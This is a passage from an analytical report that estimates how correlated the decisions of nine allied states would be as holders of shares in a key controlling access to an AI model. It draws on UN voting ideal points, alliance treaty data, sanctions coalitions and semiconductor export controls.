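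One dimension may also be too few. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, found a second dimension that mattered for part of the record but was unstable outside that period. They conclude that one dimension is usually enough and that separate estimates for particular issues may help.

### The current release

Voeten publishes updated ideal points on the Harvard Dataverse. The July 2025 release is the first to date positions by calendar year instead of Assembly session, because sessions increasingly run into the following year. The release takes most of its votes from the UNGA-DM data described in the previous section and includes two sets of estimates. The first uses only votes on the final passage of resolutions, including failed ones, and runs to 2024. The second adds votes on paragraphs, motions and amendments. This should make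 it more precise, although in some years a single conflict, such as the war in Gaza, accounts for a very large number of the added votes.

The correlation between the two sets is 0.985, which still leaves a typical gap of about 0.17 standard deviations between a state's two positions. That gap is not trivial when comparing allies whose positions are close together.

High correlations can also hide a shift of the whole scale. Fjelstul and colleagues re-ran the model on their fuller data, and the results correlated very highly with Voeten's earlier estimates in every session. But a state at 0 in Voeten's estimates for the first session came out at about −1.1, and one at 0 for the 74th session, which opened in 2019, came out at about 0.1. Their draws also showed no sign of convergence, meaning that the estimates had not stabilized. When they used the new positions to repeat a study of World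 Bank loans, the estimated effect of a borrower's distance from the US on the number of loan conditions fell by half, and its standard error tripled.

Raw ideal points are hard to read, so Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025), in *Fragmentation?*, rescale them. With d for the distance between two ideal points, a state's score is

score = [d(state, China) − d(state, US)] / [d(state, China) + d(state, US)]

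China scores −1, the US scores 1, and a state halfway between them scores 0. The data tables for the Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation?* (2025) give these values for Forethought's nine founders and five other states:

| State | 2021, all votes | 2023, all votes | 2021, economic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| United Kingdom | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Canada | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
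| Germany | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Australia | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Netherlands | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| South Korea | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.05 | −0.47 |
| Japan | −0.32 | 0.03 | −0.39 |
| Brazil | −0.74 | −0.65 | −0.93 |
| India | −0.89 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| South Africa | −0.92 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.88 |
| China | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

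In 2023 the ideal points of all eight of America's partners were nearer to the US than to China, but only Britain's was close to the US. The other seven were closer to each other than to the US. NCAER's *'Connector' countries in a geoeconomically fragmented world* describes the same pattern worldwide, with most emerging economies voting much like China and most of the advanced ones falling between the two powers but nearer the US.

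A state that lies beyond China, on the side away from the US, also scores above −1, because its distances from both countries grow. This is probably why Cuba (−0.52) and Iran (−0.48) looked closer to the US in 2021 than Brazil did. It also complicates comparisons between the two years. Egypt went from −0.68 to −0.99 and Algeria from −0.69 to almost −1, while Ecuador went from almost −1 to −0.55. This pattern would appear if China had moved away from the US, from near Ecuador's position to near Egypt's and Algeria's. Airaudo and colleagues suggest that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and US–China tension drew the advanced economies closer to the US, but some of that apparent movement may instead be China moving away from the US.

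The bloc a state falls into depends a good deal on the year chosen. Airaudo and colleagues define a US-leaning and a China-leaning bloc as the quarter of countries closest to each power. Using 2023 positions instead of 2021 ones moves 48% of countries to a different bloc, using only economic votes moves 31%, and starting the voting record after the Cold War moves 2%. With the 2021 positions, they estimate that countries in different blocs traded 11.8% less after the invasion, relative to countries in the same bloc. The estimate doubles to 24.1% with the 2023 positions.

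### From positions to decision correlations

How often two states make the same choice depends on what they are choosing about as well as on the distance between their ideal points, so a short distance doesn't necessarily mean a high correlation. An analyst can't determine from UN data what requests key-holders would receive. The following derivation of correlations from ideal points is therefore illustrative. It shows what an analyst would have to assume, and its numbers are not estimates for any real pair of states.

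Suppose state i consents to a request when

β·θ_i − α + noise > 0

This is the UN model with one cutpoint, α, and two outcomes, consent and refusal. Abstaining under a key threshold has the same effect as refusing, so α corresponds to the upper of the two UN cutpoints. The noise again has variance 1 and is independent between states.

*ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) derives the same form for legislatures from the idea that members prefer outcomes near their own position. Say consent would lead to an outcome at point ζ on the scale and refusal to one at ψ, and a state's loss is the square of its distance from the outcome. The advantage of consent is then

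(θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)·θ − (ζ² − ψ²)

Dividing by the standard deviation of the noise gives β and α. The ratio α/β is (ζ + ψ)/2, the midpoint between the two outcomes, and a state at that point would be indifferent. So β reflects how far apart the outcomes are and in which direction consent lies on the scale, and α reflects where the request divides the states. In practice α would also include the effect of anything that moves all governments the same way, such as strong evidence that a model is safe.

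Now let requests vary. Assume that α and β differ from one request to the next, independently of each other, with normal distributions centred on 0. Two states considering the same request face the same α and β, and this makes their support move together:

covariance = Var(α) + Var(β)·θ_i·θ_j

variance for state i = Var(α) + Var(β)·θ_i² + 1

Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives r, the latent correlation, which describes underlying support and not yet decisions. Each state consents half the time under these assumptions, and the chance that both consent is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, with the arcsine in radians. Putting that into the formula for decision correlation from the first section gives

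decision correlation = (2/π)·arcsin(r)

If both variances equal 1 and two states are at positions 2 and 1.5, their covariance is 1 + 3 = 4 and the states' variances are 6 and 4.25. This gives r = 4/√25.5 = 0.79 and a decision correlation of about 0.58, so the two states would make the same choice on 79% of requests. If the second state is at −1 instead, r falls to −0.24 and the decision correlation to about −0.15, and they would make the same choice on 42% of requests. For comparison, Chupilkin's figures imply an average US position of about 2.2 for 2001–2025.

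### How much depends on the requests

The same two pairs of states give quite different answers when the variances change:

| Var(α) | Var(β) | Positions 2 and 1.5 | Positions 2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.09 |

The like-minded pair's correlation is positive in every row, ranging from 0.33 to 0.75. The opposed pair's correlation is positive only when Var(α) is more than twice Var(β), meaning that requests differ mainly in merits that all governments recognise and only a little in whom they favour. A treaty that restricted requests to technical questions would raise the ratio of Var(α) to Var(β), and a crisis over who controls the model would lower it.

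The distance between two states' ideal points is a poor guide to how correlated their decisions are. With both variances at 1, states at 2 and 1.5 have a decision correlation of 0.58. States at 0.25 and −0.25 are also half a unit apart, but their correlation is only 0.30, because the direction of a request hardly affects a state near the centre and noise counts for more. Even two states at the same position have a correlation below 1, and at position 2 it is 0.63.

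At the other extreme, a very large increase in distance can have little effect on the correlation. Voeten writes that US votes in 2025 were so unusual that the model would push the American ideal point "all the way into outer space". In this bridge, if a partner stays at 1.5 while the US moves outwards from 2 without limit, their decision correlation never drops below 0.5. Both remain on the same side of zero, so a request that favours one side of the scale still shifts their decisions in the same direction. This may be unrealistic, because a government that far from everyone else may well object to things its partners consider routine, and a model with a single straight scale cannot represent that.

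Because the formula multiplies positions, its result also depends on where zero is, whereas distances do not. Lowering both states' positions by 1, from 2 and 1.5 to 1 and 0.5, cuts the correlation from 0.58 to 0.39. The shift that Fjelstul and colleagues found for recent sessions is much smaller and would change the correlation by only about 0.02. The harder problem is that the zero of the UN scale is an average over states and years, and requests to use a key may not be balanced around that point.

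Some other assumptions matter less. The arcsine formula is no longer exact if key-holders approve most requests, but for two states that each approve 84%, the same r of 0.79 still gives a decision correlation of about 0.53, compared with 0.58 under the formula. Omitting a second dimension is more serious. Suppose the states at 2 and 1.5 also sit at 1 and −1 on another scale, perhaps one separating countries with large data centres from those without, and that this scale affects requests as strongly as the first. The decision correlation then falls from 0.58 to 0.33.

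Probably the most doubtful assumption is that the noise is independent between states. Under this assumption, once the positions are known, one government's vote has no further bearing on another's, which rules out most of the ways allies influence each other. Two Five Eyes members relying on the same flawed intelligence report, for example, would have correlated noise. If the noise for the states at 2 and 1.5 had a correlation of 0.5, their decision correlation would rise from 0.58 to 0.70. In *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, Gallop and Minhas make the related criticism that ideal points and S-scores discount the ties among larger groups of states that a network model can capture. An analyst would want to know about these ties before estimating the size of a coalition.

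An analyst can check this against UN votes. The estimation produces a discrimination and an upper cutpoint for every vote, so the analyst can measure how much both vary, calculate the correlation the model implies for each pair of key-holders, and compare it with the pair's actual correlation on the same votes. If allies are more correlated than their positions imply, the difference is a rough measure of coordination and should be included in the covariance. The analyst can then repeat the calculation with variances taken only from contested votes, or only from votes on technology, and report the range.

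### Sponsorship, speeches and events

Sponsorship of draft resolutions, like voting, is evidence of where states stand. Governments sponsor many drafts that later pass without a vote, so an ideal-point model that treats sponsoring and not sponsoring as its two outcomes can include consensus decisions that roll calls miss. But a government might not sponsor a draft because it opposes the text, is indifferent to it, or has an overworked delegation. Sponsorship is therefore better evidence of which states would join a coalition to use the key than of which would refuse.

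Speeches may reveal a second dimension that votes don't, because Baturo and colleagues showed that text analysis of the Assembly's annual debate can place countries on several policy dimensions. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (Yoel and Revolinsky, 2026) presents about 17,700 remarks by US Secretaries of State since 1997. The attitudes expressed in these remarks towards other countries correlate with those countries' alignment with the US in UN ideal points. This is some evidence that the UN scale captures more than voting habits, but the data cover only how the US regards other countries, not how, say, Japan regards Germany.

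A more ambitious alternative draws mostly on events outside the UN. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to compile 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024 between each UN member and 24 major nations. The model scored each event from −10 for the worst conflict to +10 for the closest cooperation. For the US and Russia in 2022, it recorded six events, including American military aid to Ukraine at −8.0 and sanctions at −7.5. A pair's alignment in a given year is the weighted average score of its current and past events, with each event's weight falling by 30% a year. The data cover every pair of Forethought's nine founders, because all of them except New Zealand are among the 24 major nations.

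The measurements did fairly well when checked. Fan compared the database against 4,670 documented developments, such as new alliances and the outbreak of wars, and it contained an event in the expected direction for 92% of them. In an audit of 200 country pairs and years, human coders' scores correlated with the model's at 0.80 and with each other's at 0.76. The coders found three invented events among 856.

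Fan's index measures how well two governments get along, while ideal points based on UN votes measure whether they take the same side on third-party questions. In Fan's data, improvements in a country's index with the major nations precede faster economic growth, but measures based on UN voting show little or no such link. Governments that get along may still make different decisions, however. The one cooperative event between the US and Russia in 2022 was a prisoner exchange, which scored +7.0, but that score does not indicate whether the two would approve the same request to decrypt.

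The index may be more useful for the problem of pressure. An analyst could use the event scores to find pairs of governments that vote differently at the UN but have close ties, and test how the estimates change when their noise is allowed to be correlated.

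## What alliance treaties say about acting together

Allied governments can make similar decisions because a treaty commits them to help each other, or because one relies on the other for defence. An ideal-point model leaves out both reasons when it treats the noise in each state's decisions as independent. Treaties supply some of the missing information because they record what states have promised each other.

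### How the datasets classify promises

Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)* covers 1816 to 2012 and classifies each alliance by its strongest military promise. Type I is a defence pact, Type IIa a neutrality pact, Type IIb a non-aggression pact and Type III an entente, whose members promise only to consult in a crisis. The other main dataset, Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP), covers 1815 to 2018 and does not rank promises. According to QoG, a research institute in Gothenburg that redistributes the data, ATOP records separately whether a treaty includes each of five duties, so one treaty can be listed with several.

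| Duty in ATOP | What the state promises | Possible bearing on a key |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Active military support if someone attacks an ally | A reason to contribute a share when the attacked ally asks |
| Offence | Active military support in other circumstances | A reason to contribute even if the ally started the conflict |
| Neutrality | No help to an ally's opponent in a conflict | A duty to withhold a share from that opponent |
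| Non-aggression | No force against the ally | A reason to withhold if others would use the model against the ally |
| Consultation | Talks with allies in a crisis | Shared information before the decision |

The neutrality duty comes closest to binding a key-holder directly. QoG's definition rules out helping the ally's opponent "in any way", which would cover decrypting a model for that opponent during a war. The defence duty is vaguer in practice than in the codebook. Storm (2023) notes in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research establishment, that nearly all bilateral US defence treaties only require each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". A government could satisfy that wording by providing troops, a key share or perhaps much less. All five duties also concern armed conflict or the threat of it, while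 many decryption requests would come in peacetime.

The type of promise seems to affect behaviour. Poliscidata summarises research on civil wars between 1975 and 2017, which found that defence pacts were associated with both troops and other aid for the government under attack. States with neutrality or non-aggression pacts were no more likely to intervene for the government, but they were less likely to support the rebels. By analogy, a defence pact could lead allies to contribute key shares together, and a neutrality pact could lead them to withhold shares together.

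Promises can also be one-sided. One version of the Correlates of War data lists each state's promises to each of the others, which shows whether A protects B, B protects A, or both. This version is the right one for studying key-holders because a protected state has more reason to follow its protector than its protector has to follow it.

### How often allies keep their word

Two studies from the 1980s, by Sabrosky and by Siverson and King, counted an alliance as honoured if a state joined its ally's war, and found that this happened in only 27% and 23% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties do not require fighting, or apply only to certain opponents or regions. They read the treaties to work out which wars triggered which promises, and found that allies kept those promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945.

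Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the same approach to wars up to 2003 and found much lower rates than Leeds and colleagues. Storm reports these rates as 50% for all types of promise and 41.18% for defence pacts. Storm also counts 59 cases up to 1944 and 43 afterwards, and quotes a further rate of 13.95%. The 13.95% matches 6 of the 43 later cases, and the 41.18% matches 42 of all 102. If those are the right fractions, allies honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments (61%) before 1945 and only 6 of 43 afterwards. Most of the gap between the two studies would then come from the added years. The rest may come from the mix of promises, since Leeds and colleagues' figure includes promises not to attack an ally, which are easier to keep than promises to fight.

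The newest estimate is closer to the older one. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) conclude that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two centuries. They too find that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, especially those with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure for these larger alliances.

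In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's design, one war can trigger several treaties, and each counts separately. If five allies all stay out of the same war, that counts as five broken promises, even though the five governments made the same decision. A low rate of honouring commitments is therefore compatible with highly correlated decisions among the allies who broke them.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also set a high threshold for honouring a defence pact. They count a state as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, so arms, bases and limited uses of force do not count. For example, they code the US commitment to Taiwan as broken in the 1958 crisis between Taiwan and China, although the US took military measures. Contributing a key share is more like sending arms than sending an army, so these rates probably understate how readily an ally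 would contribute one.

### Why wars are a biased test

These calculations include only alliances that were tested by a war. Storm finds that 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 were tested, compared with 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. An alliance that everyone expects to hold may deter attackers and so never appear in the data.

*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* supports this. It finds that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets in disputes, which would make the recorded rate too low. But it also finds that disputes involving unreliable alliances are the least likely to escalate, which would keep some of the worst cases out of the war data and raise the rate. An analyst can't correct for the bias without knowing the size of both effects.

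The data are thinnest for the alliances most relevant here. NATO has invoked its collective defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the datasets exclude that case because the attacker was not a state. Storm identifies five tests of US defence commitments from 1945 to 2003, and the US fails all five. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The US had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for both.

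### Shared interests and dependence

An alliance can raise the correlation between two states' decisions because the states want the same thing, which is often why they signed the treaty. Researchers have long used alliances as a sign of similar preferences, although Baturo and colleagues note that alliances reveal little about states without them. A weaker ally may also do what a stronger one asks because it fears losing the stronger ally's protection.

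The difference between sharing a state's interests and depending on it matters most for a key meant to restrain the stronger state. If the US seized the project's data centres and asked its partners to decrypt the model, those that merely share its interests could still refuse, but those that depend on it might be unable to.

Dependence on the same patron also correlates the decisions of allies that have few ties to each other. Suppose that each of two allies copies the patron's decision with probability c and otherwise decides independently, and that all three states approve requests at the same rate. Each ally's decisions then have a correlation of c with the patron's, and the two allies' decisions have a correlation of c² with each other. With c = 0.5, these correlations are 0.5 and 0.25. If the patron presses both allies in the same crises, so that either both copy it or neither does,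 the correlation between the allies rises to c.

Weaker allies that rely on a patron do not always want what it wants. Henke's *Article Review 112 on "Divided Priorities"* (2019) discusses work by Krebs and Spindel that challenges the idea that weaker allies value a patron's military interventions elsewhere as proof it would fight for them. A distant war can use up forces that an ally would rather have nearby. Allies can also reduce their dependence on a patron. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland raised its military budget by 60% despite a US pledge to defend NATO territory, according to IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*.

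### The nine founders' treaties

All eight of America's partners in the Forethought design have signed a defence treaty with it.

| Key-holder | Defence treaty with the US | Other founders in the same treaty |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Canada, Germany, Netherlands | North Atlantic Treaty (NATO) | Each other |
| Australia | ANZUS | New Zealand |
| New Zealand | ANZUS, with the US obligation suspended in 1986 | Australia |
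| Japan | Bilateral treaty | None |
| South Korea | Bilateral treaty | None |

NATO's Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all (Belfer Center, *NATO's Article 5 Explained*). The Pacific treaties remain in force, but the Lieber Institute at West Point says it is still unclear what help they require and where they apply.

New Zealand is the exception. In the 1980s its government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its waters, and the US responded by suspending its treaty obligations. ADST, an association that records the history of American diplomacy, quotes the US description of New Zealand as "a friend, but not an ally". World Factbook's *Australia-New Zealand-United States Security Treaty (ANZUS)* still lists the suspension. The dispute showed that the US would withdraw protection from an ally that refused it something important, and that an ally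 might accept the loss. A dataset of treaty membership alone would not show this.

Nine states form 36 pairs, and the treaties in the table cover 15 of them. These include all eight pairs containing the US, though the treaty cover for one is partly suspended, but only 7 of the 28 pairs among its partners. In UN votes in 2023, by contrast, seven of the eight partners were closer to each other than to the US. The partners seem to rely mostly on the US even though they agree mostly with each other, so US pressure in a crisis could reverse the alignment seen in their votes.

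### How allies responded to US demands in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases offer some evidence of how far this dependence goes. On 21 September 2025, Britain, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state despite long-standing US opposition, according to Michigan Public's *U.K., Canada and Australia recognize a Palestinian state, despite U.S. opposition* (2025). Japan and Germany opposed recognition, though they may have had their own reasons, according to Maravi Express' *Britain, Canada, Australia and Portugal formally recognise Palestinian state, deepening Israel's isolation*. The three governments that defied the US did so on a largely symbolic question, where the consequences of disagreeing were fairly minor.

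The US had more success in a dispute over shipping emissions. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a plan to put a price on ships' carbon emissions. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and all 27 EU members voted yes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* describes how the US threatened retaliation before and during the October meeting that was due to adopt the plan. Delegates instead voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. Japan and South Korea abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*.

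US pressure is a plausible explanation for their change of position but not the only one, since China and India, which are not US allies, also dropped their earlier support. Abstaining was enough to help the US in this vote, because postponement would have failed if nine of the abstaining states had voted no. In a key decision, abstaining amounts to refusing, so it would help a patron that wants the model to stay encrypted but not one that wants to decrypt it. Under the 6-of-9 rule, the US could block decryption if three partners did nothing, but it would need five to contribute their shares before it could use the model.

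Allies resisted a more direct demand in March 2026, when President Trump asked other countries to send warships to reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the US-Israeli war with Iran. The strait normally carries a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Germany declined or stalled, even though Trump warned that a rebuff could be "very bad for the future of NATO". Reuters' *US Allies Rebuff Trump's Request for Support in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Germany ruled out any mission for the time being and Britain was more circumspect. According to CFR's *Coalitions of the Willing and the Strait of Hormuz*, Trump later posted that the US no longer needed or wanted its allies' help.

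Five refusals would be one more than the four needed to block decryption under Forethought's rule. But sending ships risked lives and a wider war, while contributing a key share would carry no comparable immediate danger. The allies were also under little treaty pressure to send ships, because defence obligations apply when an ally is attacked, and Iran closed the strait in response to US and Israeli attacks. The episode is good evidence that dependent allies don't always comply, but weaker evidence that the same five would refuse to decrypt.

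### Putting treaties into the estimate

An analyst could use a defence treaty to set a minimum correlation. If UN votes implied a correlation of 0.1 between the US and Japan, the analyst might raise it to 0.3 on the grounds that repeated votes on the Middle East make the two look less close on security than they are. The minimum is hard to choose because the rate at which allies honour commitments is not a correlation. Suppose a state supports half of all requests, and its ally approves two thirds of those. Their correlation is 0 if the ally also approves two thirds of the requests the state opposes, 0.33 if it approves one third of them, and 0.71 if it approves none. The war studies measure only how allies respond when a state wants help, so their results are compatible with all three cases.

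Minimum correlations also have to be consistent with each other. If the US had a correlation of 0.5 with each of its eight partners, the partners' average correlation with one another would have to be at least 0.14. Raising the correlations only for pairs that include the US can therefore produce a set of correlations that no nine states could have.

An analyst could instead use treaties to define blocs. This might work for a group that included both US and Chinese allies, but it puts all nine of Forethought's founders in one bloc, or eight if the analyst leaves out New Zealand. It also encourages analysts to wrongly treat states without a mutual treaty as independent. Japan and South Korea have no defence treaty with each other, but both rely on the US, and American pressure could lead them to make the same decision.

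For a key meant to restrain the US, the best option is to give each ally a separate chance of copying the US, which a later copying model can turn into coalition sizes. The analyst would estimate the rest of each ally's behaviour from votes on which the US applied little pressure, to avoid counting the same influence twice. The chance of copying should probably be higher for refusals than for approvals, given how useful abstaining alone was in the shipping dispute. The Hormuz refusals are a reason to include values near zero in the range. The chance should also differ between allies. New Zealand has already gone without the American guarantee, so it might have a lower value than South Korea, which has more to lose.

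## Sanctions coalitions as evidence of joint refusal

Governments give up very little when they vote at the UN, and wars test alliances too rarely to show much about most pairs of states. Sanctions partly avoid both problems, because governments impose them often and usually lose trade, investment or cheap fuel by doing so. Sanctions are also the closest historical parallel to withholding shares of a key, because several governments jointly deny something valuable to a state that wants it.

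### How a sanction differs from a withheld share

Four refusals are enough to block decryption under Forethought's rule, but no set number of states can cut off a sanctions target, because states outside the coalition can keep trading with it. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that trade between Russia and each of China, India and Turkey became cheaper after 2021, possibly by enough to offset Russia's losses from sanctions. Simulations in Economic Policy's *The value of coalitions* suggest that Russia's losses would have been about 22% larger if China had joined. A sanctioning state can also weaken the sanctions by enforcing its own rules loosely, whereas a key-holder with a single share can't partly withhold it.

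A government that stays out of sanctions because it expects the target to buy elsewhere may therefore still be willing to withhold a key share, and its refusal would count fully towards a block.

Sanctions also require a government to act, while a key-holder can refuse by doing nothing. According to Castellum.AI's *What Are Countries Doing to Counter Russia's War?*, most countries have no sanctions programme of their own and instead apply measures adopted by the UN or the EU. The UN could not sanction Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, and New Zealand had to pass a new law before it could impose sanctions. Joining a sanctions coalition is therefore fairly good evidence that a government would refuse jointly with others, but staying out is weak evidence that it would not. Neither is much evidence of which governments would collude to use a key.

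### What the datasets record

The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest collection of sanctions cases, with 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. Each entry gives the states imposing the sanctions, the target, the type of measure and the stated aims. One version lists the sanctions by country pair. Describing the previous release in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues (2022) report that about two thirds of cases are unilateral (imposed by a single country), a share that has been fairly stable since 1950. Most of the rest come from the UN, the EU, or the EU together with neighbours that adopt its measures. The United States accounted for 47% of the world's sanctions in 2020, and Yalcin and colleagues find that its share has changed little since.

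These figures make governments look more independent than they are. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland all sanctioned Russia in early 2022, but each appears as a separate entry because each issued its own measures. When Britain left the EU, it kept the EU's existing sanctions under its own name, so unilateral British cases jumped even though Britain was mostly sanctioning the same targets as before. It is better to compare which targets each pair of key-holders sanctioned, and when, than to rely on the unilateral label. Each decision should count once, not once for every year it remains in force, because governments seldom lift sanctions.

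Turning that comparison into a decision correlation requires a list of occasions on which both governments could have imposed sanctions, and no dataset provides one. Suppose that two states have each sanctioned 20 countries, 15 of them the same. (The figures are invented.) The correlation depends heavily on which other countries the analyst includes as possible targets:

| Possible targets | Number | Correlation |
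|---|---|---|
| Nearly every country | 190 | 0.72 |
| Countries that any state has sanctioned | 50 | 0.58 |
| Countries that at least one of the two has sanctioned | 25 | −0.25 |

The first row counts as an agreement every country that neither state had reason to sanction. The third row leaves out every case in which both states considered sanctions and decided against them. A reasonable compromise is to use countries whose conduct the General Assembly has condemned, since the vote shows that governments faced the question.

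The other main dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers 1945 to 2005 and includes threats as well as sanctions. The Global Sanctions Data Base leaves out threats, so it omits joint threats that worked without sanctions being imposed. The Italian research institute IAI points out that this is the best outcome for the states making the threat.

Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, used TIES to test whether UN voting predicts which states join a sanctions coalition. For 173 multilateral trade sanctions between 1962 and 2000, Wei compared the states that took part with all those that could have, which gave about 19,000 pairs of a state and a sanction. The odds that a state joined fell by about 90% for each unit of distance between its ideal point and that of the country leading the sanctions. A unit is a large gap, roughly one standard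 deviation of all states' positions. The pressure a state's trade could add on the target had no consistent effect on whether it joined.

This is good evidence that UN votes carry information about costly decisions as well as symbolic ones. But it concerns how close each state is to the leader, and two followers could both be close to the leader without being close to each other. The leader also chooses whom to approach. In Wei's model, the leader weighs what a partner would add against the concessions or payments needed to recruit it, so some distant states may be missing from the coalition because nobody asked them to join. A key-sharing treaty, by contrast, would put each request to every key-holder.

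### The vote on Ukraine and the sanctions that followed

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the General Assembly condemned it by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Another 12 members were absent (Parry and Zamfir, 2022). Castellum.AI, which sells sanctions data, lists 45 governments that imposed sanctions on Russia or pledged to adopt those of the US and EU. One of them, Taiwan, is not a UN member. The other 44 all voted yes, according to the country-by-country record in Wessel and Deen (2026), *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster*. The list therefore includes 31% of the members that voted yes and none of the 52 that voted no, abstained or were absent.

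| Group | Voted yes | Imposed or pledged sanctions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Rest of Europe, with Turkey and Georgia | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 29 | 5 | 17% |
| Middle East | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| Africa | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 141 | 44 | 31% |

The exact share varies slightly by source. Syropoulos and colleagues record sanctions by 40 UN members in 2022, up to May, or 28% of the yes-voters. Their list for that year does not include Monaco, Montenegro, New Zealand or Ukraine.

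All 141 states made the same choice in the vote, but only 57% of the possible pairs among them made the same choice on sanctions. In most of those matching pairs, both states imposed no sanctions. Both imposed them in just 10% of all pairs. An analyst who used the vote to estimate the size of the sanctions coalition against Russia would have overestimated it by a factor of more than three.

Some of the 97 states that stayed out had no legal means of joining. Völkerrechtsblog's *Summoning solidarity through sanctions* adds that international law does not oblige states to join others' sanctions, that joining can expose them to legal claims, and that many governments saw a double standard in the Western response. Wessel and Deen also point to dependence on Russian fuel, fertiliser and weapons. Turkey, for example, gets about a third of its gas from Russia.

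Turkey, Israel and Serbia are the most informative cases. All three voted yes, and Castellum.AI says all three can impose sanctions on their own authority, but none did. Serbia often votes with the EU but refuses to join its sanctions. Governments like these voted to condemn Russia but were not willing to accept losses to act against it.

The pattern is reversed among close American allies. All nine of Forethought's founders voted yes and imposed sanctions, including Japan and New Zealand, whose UN voting in 2023 placed them almost exactly halfway between the US and China. UN votes may therefore understate how readily these governments act together when they see a serious threat to security. But an analyst can't calculate a correlation from a single case in which all nine made the same choice. The nine may follow each other closely, or each may have found the case for sanctions overwhelming.

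Members of the same coalition also differed in how much effort they made. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the states imposing them by about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. The effect was largest for the US and Canada and smallest for Britain and Japan, though these differences may partly reflect what each country traded with Russia. A key-holder can only say yes or no, and governments whose sanctions were mild might be the first to change sides if they faced that choice.

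### Export controls on chip-making machines

The controls on machines for making advanced chips are the closest case in technology. They resemble a divided key more than the sanctions on Russia do, because a few companies in the US, the Netherlands and Japan make equipment that China can't easily buy elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It also sells less advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

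In October 2022, the US became the first of the three countries to act, restricting exports of 11 types of chipmaking equipment that had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. It did so partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling machines, and partly to show allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to. The controls could not last without the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reached a deal in early 2023. Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. The Netherlands, which already kept EUV machines from China, added licence requirements for the more advanced DUV machines.

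The agreement had gaps. Japan's licensing rules apply to every destination, so their effect on China depends on how officials decide each application. Dutch rules did not stop ASML from maintaining machines that Chinese companies already owned. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that the US was pressing the Dutch government in April 2024 to end this maintenance. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* describes reports from that summer that the US had threatened to invoke the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to foreign goods made with American technology.

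The Dutch government complied with US export controls but tried to keep some control over its own decisions. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of some DUV machines from Washington, which gave it some room to decide individual cases while keeping its policy in line with America's. On 1 April 2025 it also tightened controls on measuring and inspection equipment, again following US rules closely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

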